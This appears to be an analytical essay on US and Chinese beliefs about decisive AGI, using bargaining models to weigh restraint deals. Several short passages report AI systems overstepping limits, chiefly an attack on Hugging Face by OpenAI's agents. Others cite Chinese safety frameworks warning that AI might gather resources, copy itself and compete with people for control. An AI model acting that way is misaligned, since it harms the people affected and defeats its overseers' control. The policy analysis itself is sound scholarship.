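The worked example partly supports him. As China's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.6, its gain from a mutual freeze rises from 5.6 to 33.6. But its loss from staying out of the race while the United States continues rises in the same proportion, from 5.4 to 32.4, so until the United States agrees to stop too, China has six times as much reason to build.

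Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that even extreme fear would not slow such a race. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, costs 10 to build, and has an even chance of causing a catastrophe that does 200 of harm to each country. Going first is then worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and letting the rival go first is worth −100. Each country would rather go first, though it expects to lose by doing so. If the catastrophe did 2,000 of harm, the figures would be −960 and −1,000. Going first would still be better by 40, because the expected harm from the catastrophe is the same whoever goes first.

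Fear of catastrophe can even make the race worse if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a government gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 percent. Its advantage from going first then rises from 70 to 250 as the loss from a catastrophe rises from 200 to 2,000. Tan finds that the heads of American AI companies reason this way, justifying their own haste by the carelessness of others.

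The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy if one's own country waits. Abraham and colleagues model the earlier choice of whether to race at all, where the danger can deter both countries because both can avoid it. In Tan's example, too, each country would do better if neither deployed, and a restraint agreement is meant to make that possible. The result shows why fear alone may not stop a race already under way, but it does not show that an agreement would fail. Among other measures, Tan recommends sharing the prize. In the example, going first would bring no advantage if the country that came second were sure of 40 percent of the prize. Tan also warns that monitoring could cause a final sprint if a trailing country saw that its rival was about to finish.

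Belief in AGI could also lead to sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a game where cooperation produces the most growth but each prefers to sabotage the other. Adding new weapons from AGI breakthroughs, repeated encounters or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, worries about what either country might do if it thought the other was on the verge of superintelligence, and proposes mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

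Deterrence needs shared expectations too. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each state would deter the other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this works only if each already knows that the other regards frontier AI as extremely dangerous or decisive. A skeptical Chinese government might build a large data center for ordinary purposes and not realize that Washington was prepared to attack it.

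The kind of evidence that convinces Beijing may therefore matter as much as whether it is convinced. If Beijing came to believe only that AGI would be decisive, with *p* at 0.6 and *q* still at 0.1, it would gain 33.6 more from a freeze that both countries kept than from the race, but 75.6 more from a freeze that it secretly broke while the United States complied. If the same events also raised its estimate of *q* to 0.35, the two figures would be 57.6 and 54.6, so China would do slightly better by keeping its word. An accident that frightened both governments would do more to encourage restraint than a demonstration of AI's military power.

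Tan predicts that even serious accidents will not slow the race while the competitors still expect the winner to take everything. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a small early test of that prediction. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and in September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government limited frontier training.

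## How far US and Chinese expectations still differ

In the worked example, the United States sees a 60 percent chance of decisive AGI and China sees a 10 percent chance. Neither government has published such a figure. Each estimate combines a belief about whether AGI will arrive soon with a belief about whether getting there first would settle the rivalry, and the two can change separately. The American 60 percent might come from a 75 percent chance of early arrival and an 80 percent chance that AGI would then prove decisive. The Chinese 10 percent might come from chances of 25 percent and 40 percent, respectively.

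If Chinese leaders adopted only the American view of timing, their estimate would rise to 30 percent. The joint gain from limits on China alone would fall from 27 to 16.2, and a mutual freeze would go from a net loss to a net gain of 7.2. If they adopted only the American view of value, their estimate would rise to 20 percent, and both deals would change less. They could also come to fear AI without expecting anyone to win with it. Analysts often ask whether Beijing is "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and will change everything, but the answer may differ for each of these beliefs.

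### One term with two meanings

Part of the argument over Chinese intentions is about vocabulary. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, begins with two characters that mean "general" or "general-purpose". The term can describe AI that matches people at most cognitive work, or merely AI that can do more than one job.

In a 2017 plan for developing AI, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for research on "data-driven" models and theories of 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"). Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, points out that the plan mentions the term only once, in passing. The term returned in 2023 in the official summary of a Politburo meeting led by Xi Jinping. A follow-up article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, contrasted it with specialized AI that can do only one task. Chan concludes that the leaders meant "general AI" in a loose sense.

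The article is more ambiguous than that. It equated the term with "strong AI" and described a system that generalizes as people do, which is close to the American idea. But its example was a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, and good chatbots can now do roughly that.

The city of Beijing issued measures to promote 通用人工智能 the same year. Chan sees little in them beyond ordinary support for computing, data and applications. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* instead emphasizes a passage on exploring new paths to AGI through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or other physical body). Both descriptions are fair, since the measures combine an industrial program with a research ambition.

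The central government was clearer in its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026. As translated by Qian in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the plan calls for the country to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI (通用人工智能). It separately calls for progress on general-purpose large models and industry-specific models. Qian argues that this separation makes it hard to read 通用人工智能 as just another name for a general-purpose model. The phrase "explore pathways" supports her reading, because general-purpose models are already on sale.

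The commitment is still modest. The plan mentions AI 52 times (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*), but Qian notes that the executive summary does not mention AGI. The wording also resembles the city of Beijing's from 2023, so the central government may have adopted existing language rather than reached a new conclusion about the technology.

By November 2026 the old translation problem had largely disappeared. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a center under the industry ministry, put the English letters "AGI" beside the Chinese term in a Guangming Daily essay, *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What Kind of AGI Do We Need", 2026). He wrote that people need AGI whose actions they can observe, trace and restrain.

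### Whether Beijing is racing

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China that Chinese leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, reached a similar view in February 2026 and offered three explanations. Chinese leaders are unsure that today's methods lead to AGI. They don't assume that the first to reach it wins everything, because they expect China to catch up quickly. And they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which nobody won. Better models alone might not change Beijing's mind, because only the first explanation is about timing, while the other two are about the value of AGI.

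The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had argued the opposite in 2025. In its account, Beijing pursues frontier breakthroughs and broad use of AI together, and AGI has moved from a distant research topic in 2017 to an explicit policy goal. The two interpretations differ most on two events of 2025.

In April, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world with its R1 model, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. He called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change, but as Chan observes, he did not mention AGI. The Jamestown Foundation treats the speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI, partly because Xi urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity". But the Chinese phrase, 占领先机, is closer to "seize the initiative", and Jamestown translates it elsewhere in the same article as "gaining the upper hand".

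Qian has better evidence that the Politburo was thinking about AGI. Zheng Nanning, the Xi'an Jiaotong University professor who briefed the session, thinks that to count as AGI, a machine must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act in them and adjust to what it finds. The leaders had therefore invited someone with a definite idea of AGI to teach them about AI, whether or not they accepted that idea.

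The other event was the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which aims to spread AI use throughout the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in it. The Jamestown Foundation argues that by building an "intelligent economy" on foundation models and AI agents, the State Council in effect made applied AGI a benchmark of national modernization. But the best-known target, which VandeHei reports as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, concerns how widely people use AI and is little evidence of how capable the government expects AI to become.

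Jamestown also reasons that because the 2017 plan included general AI theory under "new-generation AI", later calls for progress in new-generation AI cover AGI too. By that logic, almost any official speech on AI would count as a call for AGI. Its evidence on institutions is stronger. Two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software center in 2024, and Shanghai launched a program in 2025 covering fields including embodied, scientific and brain-inspired intelligence. A paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes local AGI initiatives in Wuhan that expose AI to real-world problems.

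These programs show that Beijing funds AGI research, and the Five-Year Plan later supported Jamestown's claim that AGI had become a stated goal. But governments fund research on many things they don't expect soon, and a state can want AGI for its economy without expecting it to decide a rivalry. So the evidence makes China look less indifferent than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke suggested, but it doesn't show that China puts the probability of decisive AGI anywhere near 60 percent.

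Chan proposed three signs that a government is racing: it imports as many advanced Nvidia chips as it can, takes over private data centers to pool their computing power, and stops companies from giving away their best models. In early 2026 he saw Beijing doing none of these. The third is the easiest to track. Xi restated China's commitment to open-source AI in July. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, read this as a sign that China was not yet ready to abandon open-source AI, though training costs and safety fears were making it harder to sustain. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentioned media reports of possible restrictions on foreign access to Chinese models, but could not tell whether they came from concern about AI safety or fear of leaking technology.

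Qian's position falls between the two camps. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". In her account, scientists and companies pursue AGI while describing their work in the language of official priorities, such as manufacturing and public services, and their ideas gradually reach the leadership. The Five-Year Plan's list of multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence closely matches the route to AGI that Chinese scientists had already been proposing. Her account explains why both camps can find documents to support them, and it best fits the evidence up to the spring of 2026.

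### After Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and gave access only to selected users. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, called for independent Chinese capability with greater urgency. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), he warned that such models give technological leaders a near-monopoly on digital power. He also warned that a blockade of advanced models and computing would gravely threaten China's national security.

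In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A government can worry about a rival's better hacking tools without expecting AGI. In the model's terms, Mythos probably raised *E*, the ordinary benefit of stronger models, at least as much as *p*. A higher *E* also means China would give up more by restraining its own development.

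The Reuters report traces Chinese policy concern about AI escaping human control to a safety framework of September 2024, prepared under the cyberspace regulator. The framework said it could not be ruled out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. An update a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newer framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. That is close to the idea behind the shortest American AGI forecasts, though regulators who list a possibility may still think it unlikely.

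Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the first time he had attended in person. News coverage such as AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) focused on his challenge to American influence over the rules for AI. But Arcesati noted in the DigiChina forum that he also spoke of "loss of control" (失控). He had used the phrase in January for future technologies in general, but this was his first known use of it for AI specifically. She thought it unclear whether Chinese leaders were worried about what Western researchers call alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match those its developers intended. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to favor a broader view of human control that includes preserving people's own judgment.

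Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group offered two explanations in the same forum. The first is that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a remote concern while those models lagged, and have begun to take it seriously as the gap closes. The second is that they want to be credible leaders of global governance, which requires them to address other countries' fears. If the first is right, Chinese expectations will keep moving toward American ones as Chinese models improve. If the second is right, officials could give the same speeches without changing their minds.

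A week after the conference, an article on the website of the journal Qiushi, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), discussed the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Its author, writing as Zhong Yan, cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI completely, as well as the American researcher Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated, and concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. But the article called for faster work on governance alongside continued development, and it blamed the accident on the American market-led approach.

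Qiushi's November warning about human survival went further, saying that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations. Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The authorities' fears for the government and social stability are better documented. VandeHei thinks Beijing worries most about AI turning against the government, and quotes Chen Yixin on "cognitive warfare against China". Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), likewise describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart.

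### The aims of Chinese companies

The heads of Chinese AI companies, whose statements Chan collects, have been much more direct about AGI than the government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's destination was AGI, using the English letters. Yang Zhilin chose the name Moonshot AI because he thought reaching AGI would be a moonshot. Zhang Peng of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said his company's original purpose was to find out what AGI ultimately is. In September 2025 Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a certainty and a starting point on the way to self-improving superintelligence. An NBC News report listed in CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) presented his speech as a challenge to the idea that China cares only about practical uses of AI.

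Some of this talk is advertising. Qian notes that Zhang gave one of his interviews just before Z.ai sold shares to the public. Liang's statements are harder to dismiss as advertising. A month after DeepSeek became famous, The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) described him as putting research ahead of income. When DeepSeek first took money from outside investors in 2026, he supplied about 20 billion yuan himself, nearly half the total. The South China Morning Post reported in June, citing a source, that he had repeatedly told investors about his commitment to AGI.

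The next month, notes from that four-hour meeting spread online. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 remarks published by the outlet Elsewhere, reports that Liang declined to chase users or high profits because he thinks restraint improves DeepSeek's chance of reaching AGI. He describes the route as a series of steps, with written reasoning in 2025 and agents in 2026, followed by continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as people do. A model that could do that might then do everything people can, including developing better AI. He puts robots last. He says the next model should first be useful to DeepSeek's own developers, which he calls the fastest way to AGI.

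Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, according to its report in Fortune (2026), and Elsewhere warned that some of the wording might differ from the original. But the June report, which came from a separate account of the meeting, agrees with the transcript's central point. DeepSeek also halted talks with further investors, partly because Liang was frustrated by the leaks. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reads the notes as showing a founder pursuing an ultimate goal in AI rather than short-term gains. He may be an exception, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls him an unusual character among China's technology leaders.

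But other companies have since begun to talk about the same mechanism. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were pursuing self-improving AI to close the gap that Mythos had opened. By November Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. The Wire China, which had published Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article, published another arguing that the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 refuted the belief that Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier.

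Companies can also work toward AGI without using the word. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new model designs in two days. Qian thinks both were attempting recursive self-improvement, though neither used the term. Other Chinese developers compete on different measures of progress. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus.

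### A slower AGI with a body

Many Chinese researchers picture a different route to AGI from the one American companies describe. American laboratories mostly expect AI to automate coding and then AI research, after which each model speeds up the next. Qian finds that Chinese scientists more often describe a loop through the physical world. A model that handles images and sound as well as text perceives its surroundings, a "world model" predicts how those surroundings will respond to an action, and a robot acts. The results become training data that improve the model. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, expects AI systems to learn first from people, then from virtual worlds and finally from the physical world.

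Supporters of this view argue that text records only what people have already expressed, while the world supplies endless new evidence. But robots have to collect that evidence in real time, so their feedback loop runs far more slowly than one made of software. A government that accepted this view would expect AGI late and would not expect a rival to reach it suddenly by running more software on more chips. A cap on very large training runs would then seem a small sacrifice.

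The theory also suits China's circumstances. Qian points out that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power but close to the world's largest manufacturing base, so they have reason to favor a path on which factories matter more than chips. She says American laboratories likewise have reason to favor a software-only path, which relies on the computing power they have in abundance. These incentives don't make either theory false. However, Liang's leaked remarks count against the idea that China has settled on an embodied path. He said world models had little to do with the upper limit of intelligence, and he put robots after automated AI research. His company, the Chinese one most clearly committed to AGI, is thus following roughly the American route.

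The Chinese government probably supports robots for a more ordinary reason. Qian suggests that it wants to make up for a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce. Many Chinese experts also still reject the American outlook altogether. Gong Ke, for instance, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand story of AGI. The scholar Di Dongsheng expects the American AI bubble to burst, according to the introduction to *China's AI Strategy* (Di).

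In June 2026 the Party journal Red Flag Manuscript published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, in which Yang Jianlei describes AI as a new tool of production, not a second kind of mind. He warns that panic about machines replacing people, or blind faith that algorithms solve everything, could lead to strategic misjudgment. He wants China to lead in basic research, but he thinks its advantages are electricity, industry and a huge number of places to apply AI.

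The difference also affects what people think is dangerous. In a People's Daily interview (2026), excerpted in English by China Daily, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes AGI as a tool with broad uses that approaches or reaches human-level intelligence. Only superintelligence alarms him, because he thinks it would be like a living thing, with its own consciousness and with thoughts that people could not understand. Someone with this view can enthusiastically support AGI without believing that it would threaten anyone or give anyone victory. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies, too, are increasingly convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence.

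### American expectations

The heads of American laboratories still give much shorter timelines than anyone in the Chinese government. In January 2026 Amodei said AI could do most or all of what software engineers do within six to twelve months, and Altman was aiming for fully automated AI research by 2028, according to Qian. In May, Anthropic said human-level AI could arrive by 2028, according to MEXC's *Anthropic warns human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By September the laboratories were talking more about danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on AI as an alien kind of mind and admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems. These American fears reach Chinese readers within days. The Chinese news site Guancha explained Pachocki's essay at length in *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), and Cowhig (2026), in *2026*,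 translates a Global Times report on similar warnings from Anthropic researchers.

American researchers outside the labs disagree more. The AI Futures Project expects a very fast takeoff, while Chan names Yann LeCun and Andrej Karpathy among the prominent skeptics. Sheehan told Thompson that he doubts superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage, and that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept.

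US officials talk as if the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. Chan finds that Biden administration officials used "race to the bomb" reasoning as a key justification for chip export controls. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described the fear that a Chinese lead would end American economic and military dominance. According to Sheehan, speaking to Thompson, Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that a superintelligent China could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the United States permanently subservient.

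Washington's conduct has been less consistent. Chan's method of judging a government by its behavior can also be applied to the United States, which in December 2025 approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. A government that expected decisive AGI within a few years would have had strong reason not to sell China such chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". A Brookings article defended it by arguing that AI progress had leveled off and superintelligence was not imminent. Progress in 2026 has disproved the first claim, but the article was right that the case for tight controls depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive.

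jacquesthibs reports that after the Shenzhen summit President Trump said AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do some "joint guardrails". These remarks suggest unease but don't include a forecast. The White House may well consider decisive AGI much less likely than Anthropic does, and its officials may disagree with each other.

Li cites reports that more than 70 percent of Americans fear that unchecked AI could cause social problems such as job losses. People can fear this without expecting AGI soon or caring who gets it first. Public worry might push Washington toward regulation, but it is poor evidence for the 60 percent in the worked example.

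### Which differences have narrowed

The US and China no longer differ much over the term AGI. In 2023 a reader could reasonably translate 通用人工智能 in a central document as "general-purpose AI", but that translation has become difficult to justify since the Five-Year Plan. Companies in both countries now also describe AI that improves AI, and Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more about systems that could "govern" their own self-improvement.

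Official views of the danger have moved closer too. In two years, loss of control went from a possibility in a Chinese technical framework to a concern in a speech by Xi and a warning about human survival in Qiushi. But the Chinese authorities respond by calling for control and governance, and dismiss American calls to slow down. This change also affects bargaining less than it might seem. If China kept *p* at 0.1 but doubled its own estimate of *q* to 0.2, a freeze would be worth 7.2 to it, less than the 9.6 the United States would lose. The model understates the effect because it includes only catastrophes in a world where AGI decides the rivalry. The attack on Hugging Face happened without such AGI, and a government could want limits just to prevent similar accidents.

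Chinese companies have moved much further toward US expectations about timing than the Chinese state has. Chan found that Chinese policy documents set dates for adopting AI but not for a leap in its abilities, and the Five-Year Plan's "explore" wording gives no date either. Most Chinese founders who expect AGI don't promise it within months. The difference between the two governments may nevertheless have shrunk, partly because Washington's behavior suggests it is less certain than US AI laboratories are.

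The widest remaining difference is over the value of being first. Since Mythos, Chinese security officials have had good reason to think that lagging behind is dangerous. VandeHei writes that both countries believe the one with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades. That is still weaker than the American belief he describes, that the first to reach superintelligence wins everything. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expressed the Chinese alternative in January 2026. Chan quotes him as saying that Chinese teams can rapidly copy a technical path once someone has proved it works. If the country in second place can catch up this way, being first matters little.

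A rough guess for late 2026 would put the Chinese government at 20 percent and the US government at 40. The belief gap would then be 20 points instead of 50, and the joint gain from limits on China alone would fall to 10.8, just enough to cover 10.8 points of lost growth in China and leaving nothing to share. A mutual freeze would be worth 4.8 to the two countries together, but China would have to pay the United States at least 6.4 to join.

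## Whether either side can believe what the other says it expects

The rough estimates of 20 and 40 percent rest on speeches, plans, investments and leaks, and many of the people behind these had reasons to mislead. Each government sees only what the other says and does, not how likely the other really thinks decisive AGI is. In a negotiation over limits, either could gain a great deal by lying convincingly about its estimate.

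### Four reasons to mislead

A state that doubts AGI will be decisive can demand more in return for limits by pretending to think it more likely. In the worked example, China gives decisive AGI a 10 percent chance and would accept limits for anything above 5.4 points. If China persuaded Washington that its estimate was 40 percent, American negotiators would think it needed at least 21.6 points. The pretense would fail if it led Washington to give up on a deal or tighten chip controls.

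A state convinced that AGI is coming wants to hide how urgently it seeks limits. If the United States put the chance of AGI at 60 percent, it would offer concessions worth up to 32.4 in return for Chinese limits. If Beijing thought the US estimate was only 30 percent, it would expect concessions worth no more than 16.2 and might settle for much less.

A state that wants AGI may also pretend not to care about it so that its rival relaxes. A Chinese government that secretly expected to win with AGI would want Washington to keep selling it chips and to see no need for a crash program. Chinese technologists and officials increasingly argue that large language models are not the most strategic path, an argument the Council on Foreign Relations calls "self-serving." They may have sincerely come to believe it because it suits a country short of computing power.

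Companies and governments can also gain by exaggerating AGI. AI companies sell shares based on their prospects, and officials who want a budget or an export control need a threat to justify it. People's Daily's *「中国AI脅威論」はこれまでの「中国脅威論」の焼き直しにすぎない* (2026), from the newspaper's Japanese edition, cites a WIRED report that a group called Build American AI paid influencers large sums to spread the idea of a Chinese AI threat. Global Times likewise attributed Amodei's warnings about China to commercial interests.

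Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, denied that the fears were a marketing stunt. In the post that Smith reprinted, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He is more credible than his former employers because he gave up his job to say this. If he is right, American companies understate the danger they expect, whether or not they also misstate the profits they expect.

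China might exaggerate its interest in AGI to get more in return for accepting limits, or play it down to look harmless, so Washington cannot assume that Chinese statements always err in the same direction. But in 2026 nobody was publicly offering China anything in exchange for limits, so Beijing had little reason to exaggerate its interest and more reason to play it down. Chinese statements that play down interest in AGI therefore deserve somewhat more suspicion than those that express enthusiasm.

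### Why asking does not settle it

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. Part of his answer is that leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and incentives to misrepresent it.

In James Fearon's model, one state can seize some territory, and the other then accepts the loss or goes to war. Suppose the second state can first announce what it would fight for. If a tough announcement led the first state to seize less, every opponent would make one, however unwilling it was to fight. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and seizes as much as it would have without it. German leaders in 1914 faced this problem. Had they asked Britain and Russia what they would fight for, they would have had reason to doubt the answers. Similarly,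 if Washington offered larger concessions whenever Beijing said it believed in AGI, Beijing would say so whatever it thought.

A statement is informative only if it is backed by an action whose burdens a state with less resolve might not want to bear. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops, and staking a leader's standing at home on a promise.

Spending on AGI is a believable sign of conviction if someone who doubted AGI would find it too expensive. Doubt is believable when it leads to actions that a believer would consider too dangerous. The 20 billion yuan that Liang Wenfeng put into DeepSeek is better evidence of his conviction than any interview, though it isn't evidence of what the Politburo believes. American approval of H200 chip sales and Beijing's tolerance of open-source models are signs of doubt, but weak ones, because chip sales earn money and free models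 win users abroad.

Signing a restraint agreement would be a stronger signal than any of these. At a payment of 18.9, China would expect to gain only if its estimate was below 35 percent. Washington could learn more from the reply to such an offer than from years of speeches, provided inspectors could catch cheating, because a government that planned to cheat would sign for almost any payment. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since it might come from conviction about AGI, pride, or hope of a better offer.

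### What Beijing would learn from an offer

A generous offer would inform Beijing too, and two results from economic theory set out how much it should learn.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start from the same beliefs and then receive different information. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal.

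Suppose the American and Chinese governments both see a 50 percent chance that AGI will be decisive, and each runs one secret test. A positive result is three times as likely if AGI will be decisive, and a negative result is three times as likely if it won't. The American test comes out positive, so Washington moves to 75 percent. The Chinese test comes out negative, so Beijing moves to 25 percent. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel, so both return to 50 percent. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", but add that Aumann's result needs many strong assumptions.

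Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this reasoning to markets. Their traders begin with an allocation that no trade could improve for everyone, given their beliefs at the time. Each trader then receives private information. However different their information is, they can never agree on a trade, because a trader's willingness to trade reveals what that trader knows.

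In the worked example's one-sided deal, the limits benefit the United States exactly as much as they harm China for any given probability of decisive AGI. Suppose both governments initially put that probability at 40 percent. American laboratories then give Washington secret evidence that leaves its estimate at 20, 40 or 60 percent, and Beijing considers these three outcomes equally likely. The limits are worth 10.8, 21.6 or 32.4 to Washington, respectively.

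If Washington offers 18.9, it would be overpaying in the lowest case, so Beijing can rule that case out. The limits cost China an average of 27 in the other two, so Beijing refuses. If Washington raises the offer to 25, only the highest case is left, in which the limits cost China 32.4, so Beijing refuses again. An offer of 10 would make sense in all three cases, but the limits cost China an average of 21.6 across them. Beijing should refuse at every price, because Washington would only ever offer less than the limits were worth.

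If the whole belief gap came from secret American evidence, the one-sided deal would collapse as soon as Washington proposed it. But the two governments probably did not start from the same beliefs. Suppose that before any secret evidence the United States was at 40 percent and China at 10 percent. Evidence strong enough to move the United States to 60 percent would move China only to 20 percent, even if the offer revealed all of it. China's minimum price would double to 10.8 and the joint gain would fall from 27 to 21.6, but a deal would still be possible. Negotiation removes only the part of the gap that comes from secret evidence, not the part that comes from different starting beliefs.

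Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. He attributes disagreements that don't come from different information to emotion, or to a world so complex that analysts reason their way to different answers. The second explanation seems to fit forecasts of a technology without precedent. If so, the two sides could still honestly disagree after a long exchange of evidence.

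The no-trade result also fails when the parties have another reason to deal. An AI race exposes both countries to a catastrophe they would like to avoid, so a deal could leave both better off. Suppose limits on China halved the chance of catastrophe, *q*, to 0.05. They would then be worth 13.8, 27.6 or 41.4 to the United States in the three cases, and would cost China 9.8, 19.6 or 29.4. If the United States offered 26, China could infer that the evidence was middling or strong. China would then expect to lose 24.5, so it could accept.

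### Waiting for the other side to come round

Hope that the other side will change its mind may be a bigger obstacle to agreement than the offer itself. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011) reviews models of negotiators who don't share starting beliefs and are each too hopeful about their own bargaining power. In an earlier paper, Yildiz proved that even these negotiators agree at once if both will stay optimistic enough for long enough.

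This changes if the negotiators can learn from experience as they bargain, as in *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004). Each expects experience to prove it right and make the other more reasonable, so they wait and settle only at a date that was predictable from the start. They settle immediately if they learn slowly enough, but the delay can be arbitrarily long if they are patient enough.

These models concern bargaining power rather than AGI, but the same motive applies to the limits, though it works differently in the two kinds of deal. Suppose the rough guess of 40 percent for the United States and 20 percent for China is right, and *q* is 0.1. China would pay up to 11.2 for a mutual freeze, and the United States would need at least 6.4. Washington expects China's estimate to rise to 40 percent, at which point China would pay up to 22.4. A Chinese government that, like Di, expected the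 American AI bubble to burst would think Washington's estimate was about to fall to 20 percent, at which point Washington would ask for only 3.2. Both sides therefore have a reason to hold out for better terms, even though a deal is available today.

For limits on China alone, both governments have a reason to hurry, because each expects the terms to get worse for it. Washington expects China's minimum price to rise from 10.8 to 21.6 as Beijing comes to share American expectations of AGI. Beijing expects the most Washington would pay to fall from 21.6 to 10.8 as Americans lose their enthusiasm for AGI.

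In Yildiz's model, optimistic negotiators who face a nearby deadline wait until just before it to agree. The expiry of the trade truce on 10 January 2027 could have the same effect on talks about tariffs and chips. Limits on frontier AI have no such deadline, because the two governments disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether its arrival would matter.

Evidence that both sides can see may substitute for trust in what the other says it expects. In *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, Vasserman and Yildiz (2018) studied litigants who are each too confident about the judge and who know that public information about the case may arrive before the trial. They settle as soon as it arrives. The closest example in 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face, which both governments could study. A frightening result that stayed inside an American laboratory would not serve the same purpose.

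### The charge of fearmongering

Smith wants Americans to make China "properly scared" of AI. But Chinese readers have reason to doubt American warnings, because they know that warnings are easy to issue and that the United States would benefit if fear made China slow down.

The Chinese press did report the warnings. The story Cowhig translated, about Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity, appeared on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. By 14 September, a Global Times editorial had argued that the essay only looked like a rational statement about safety, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

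The foreign ministry made its charge of fearmongering the same day. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) carried remarks in which spokesperson Guo Jiakun objected to the way Americans use the danger but did not deny it. So the charge is evidence of distrust, but little evidence of how likely Chinese leaders think decisive AGI or catastrophe is.

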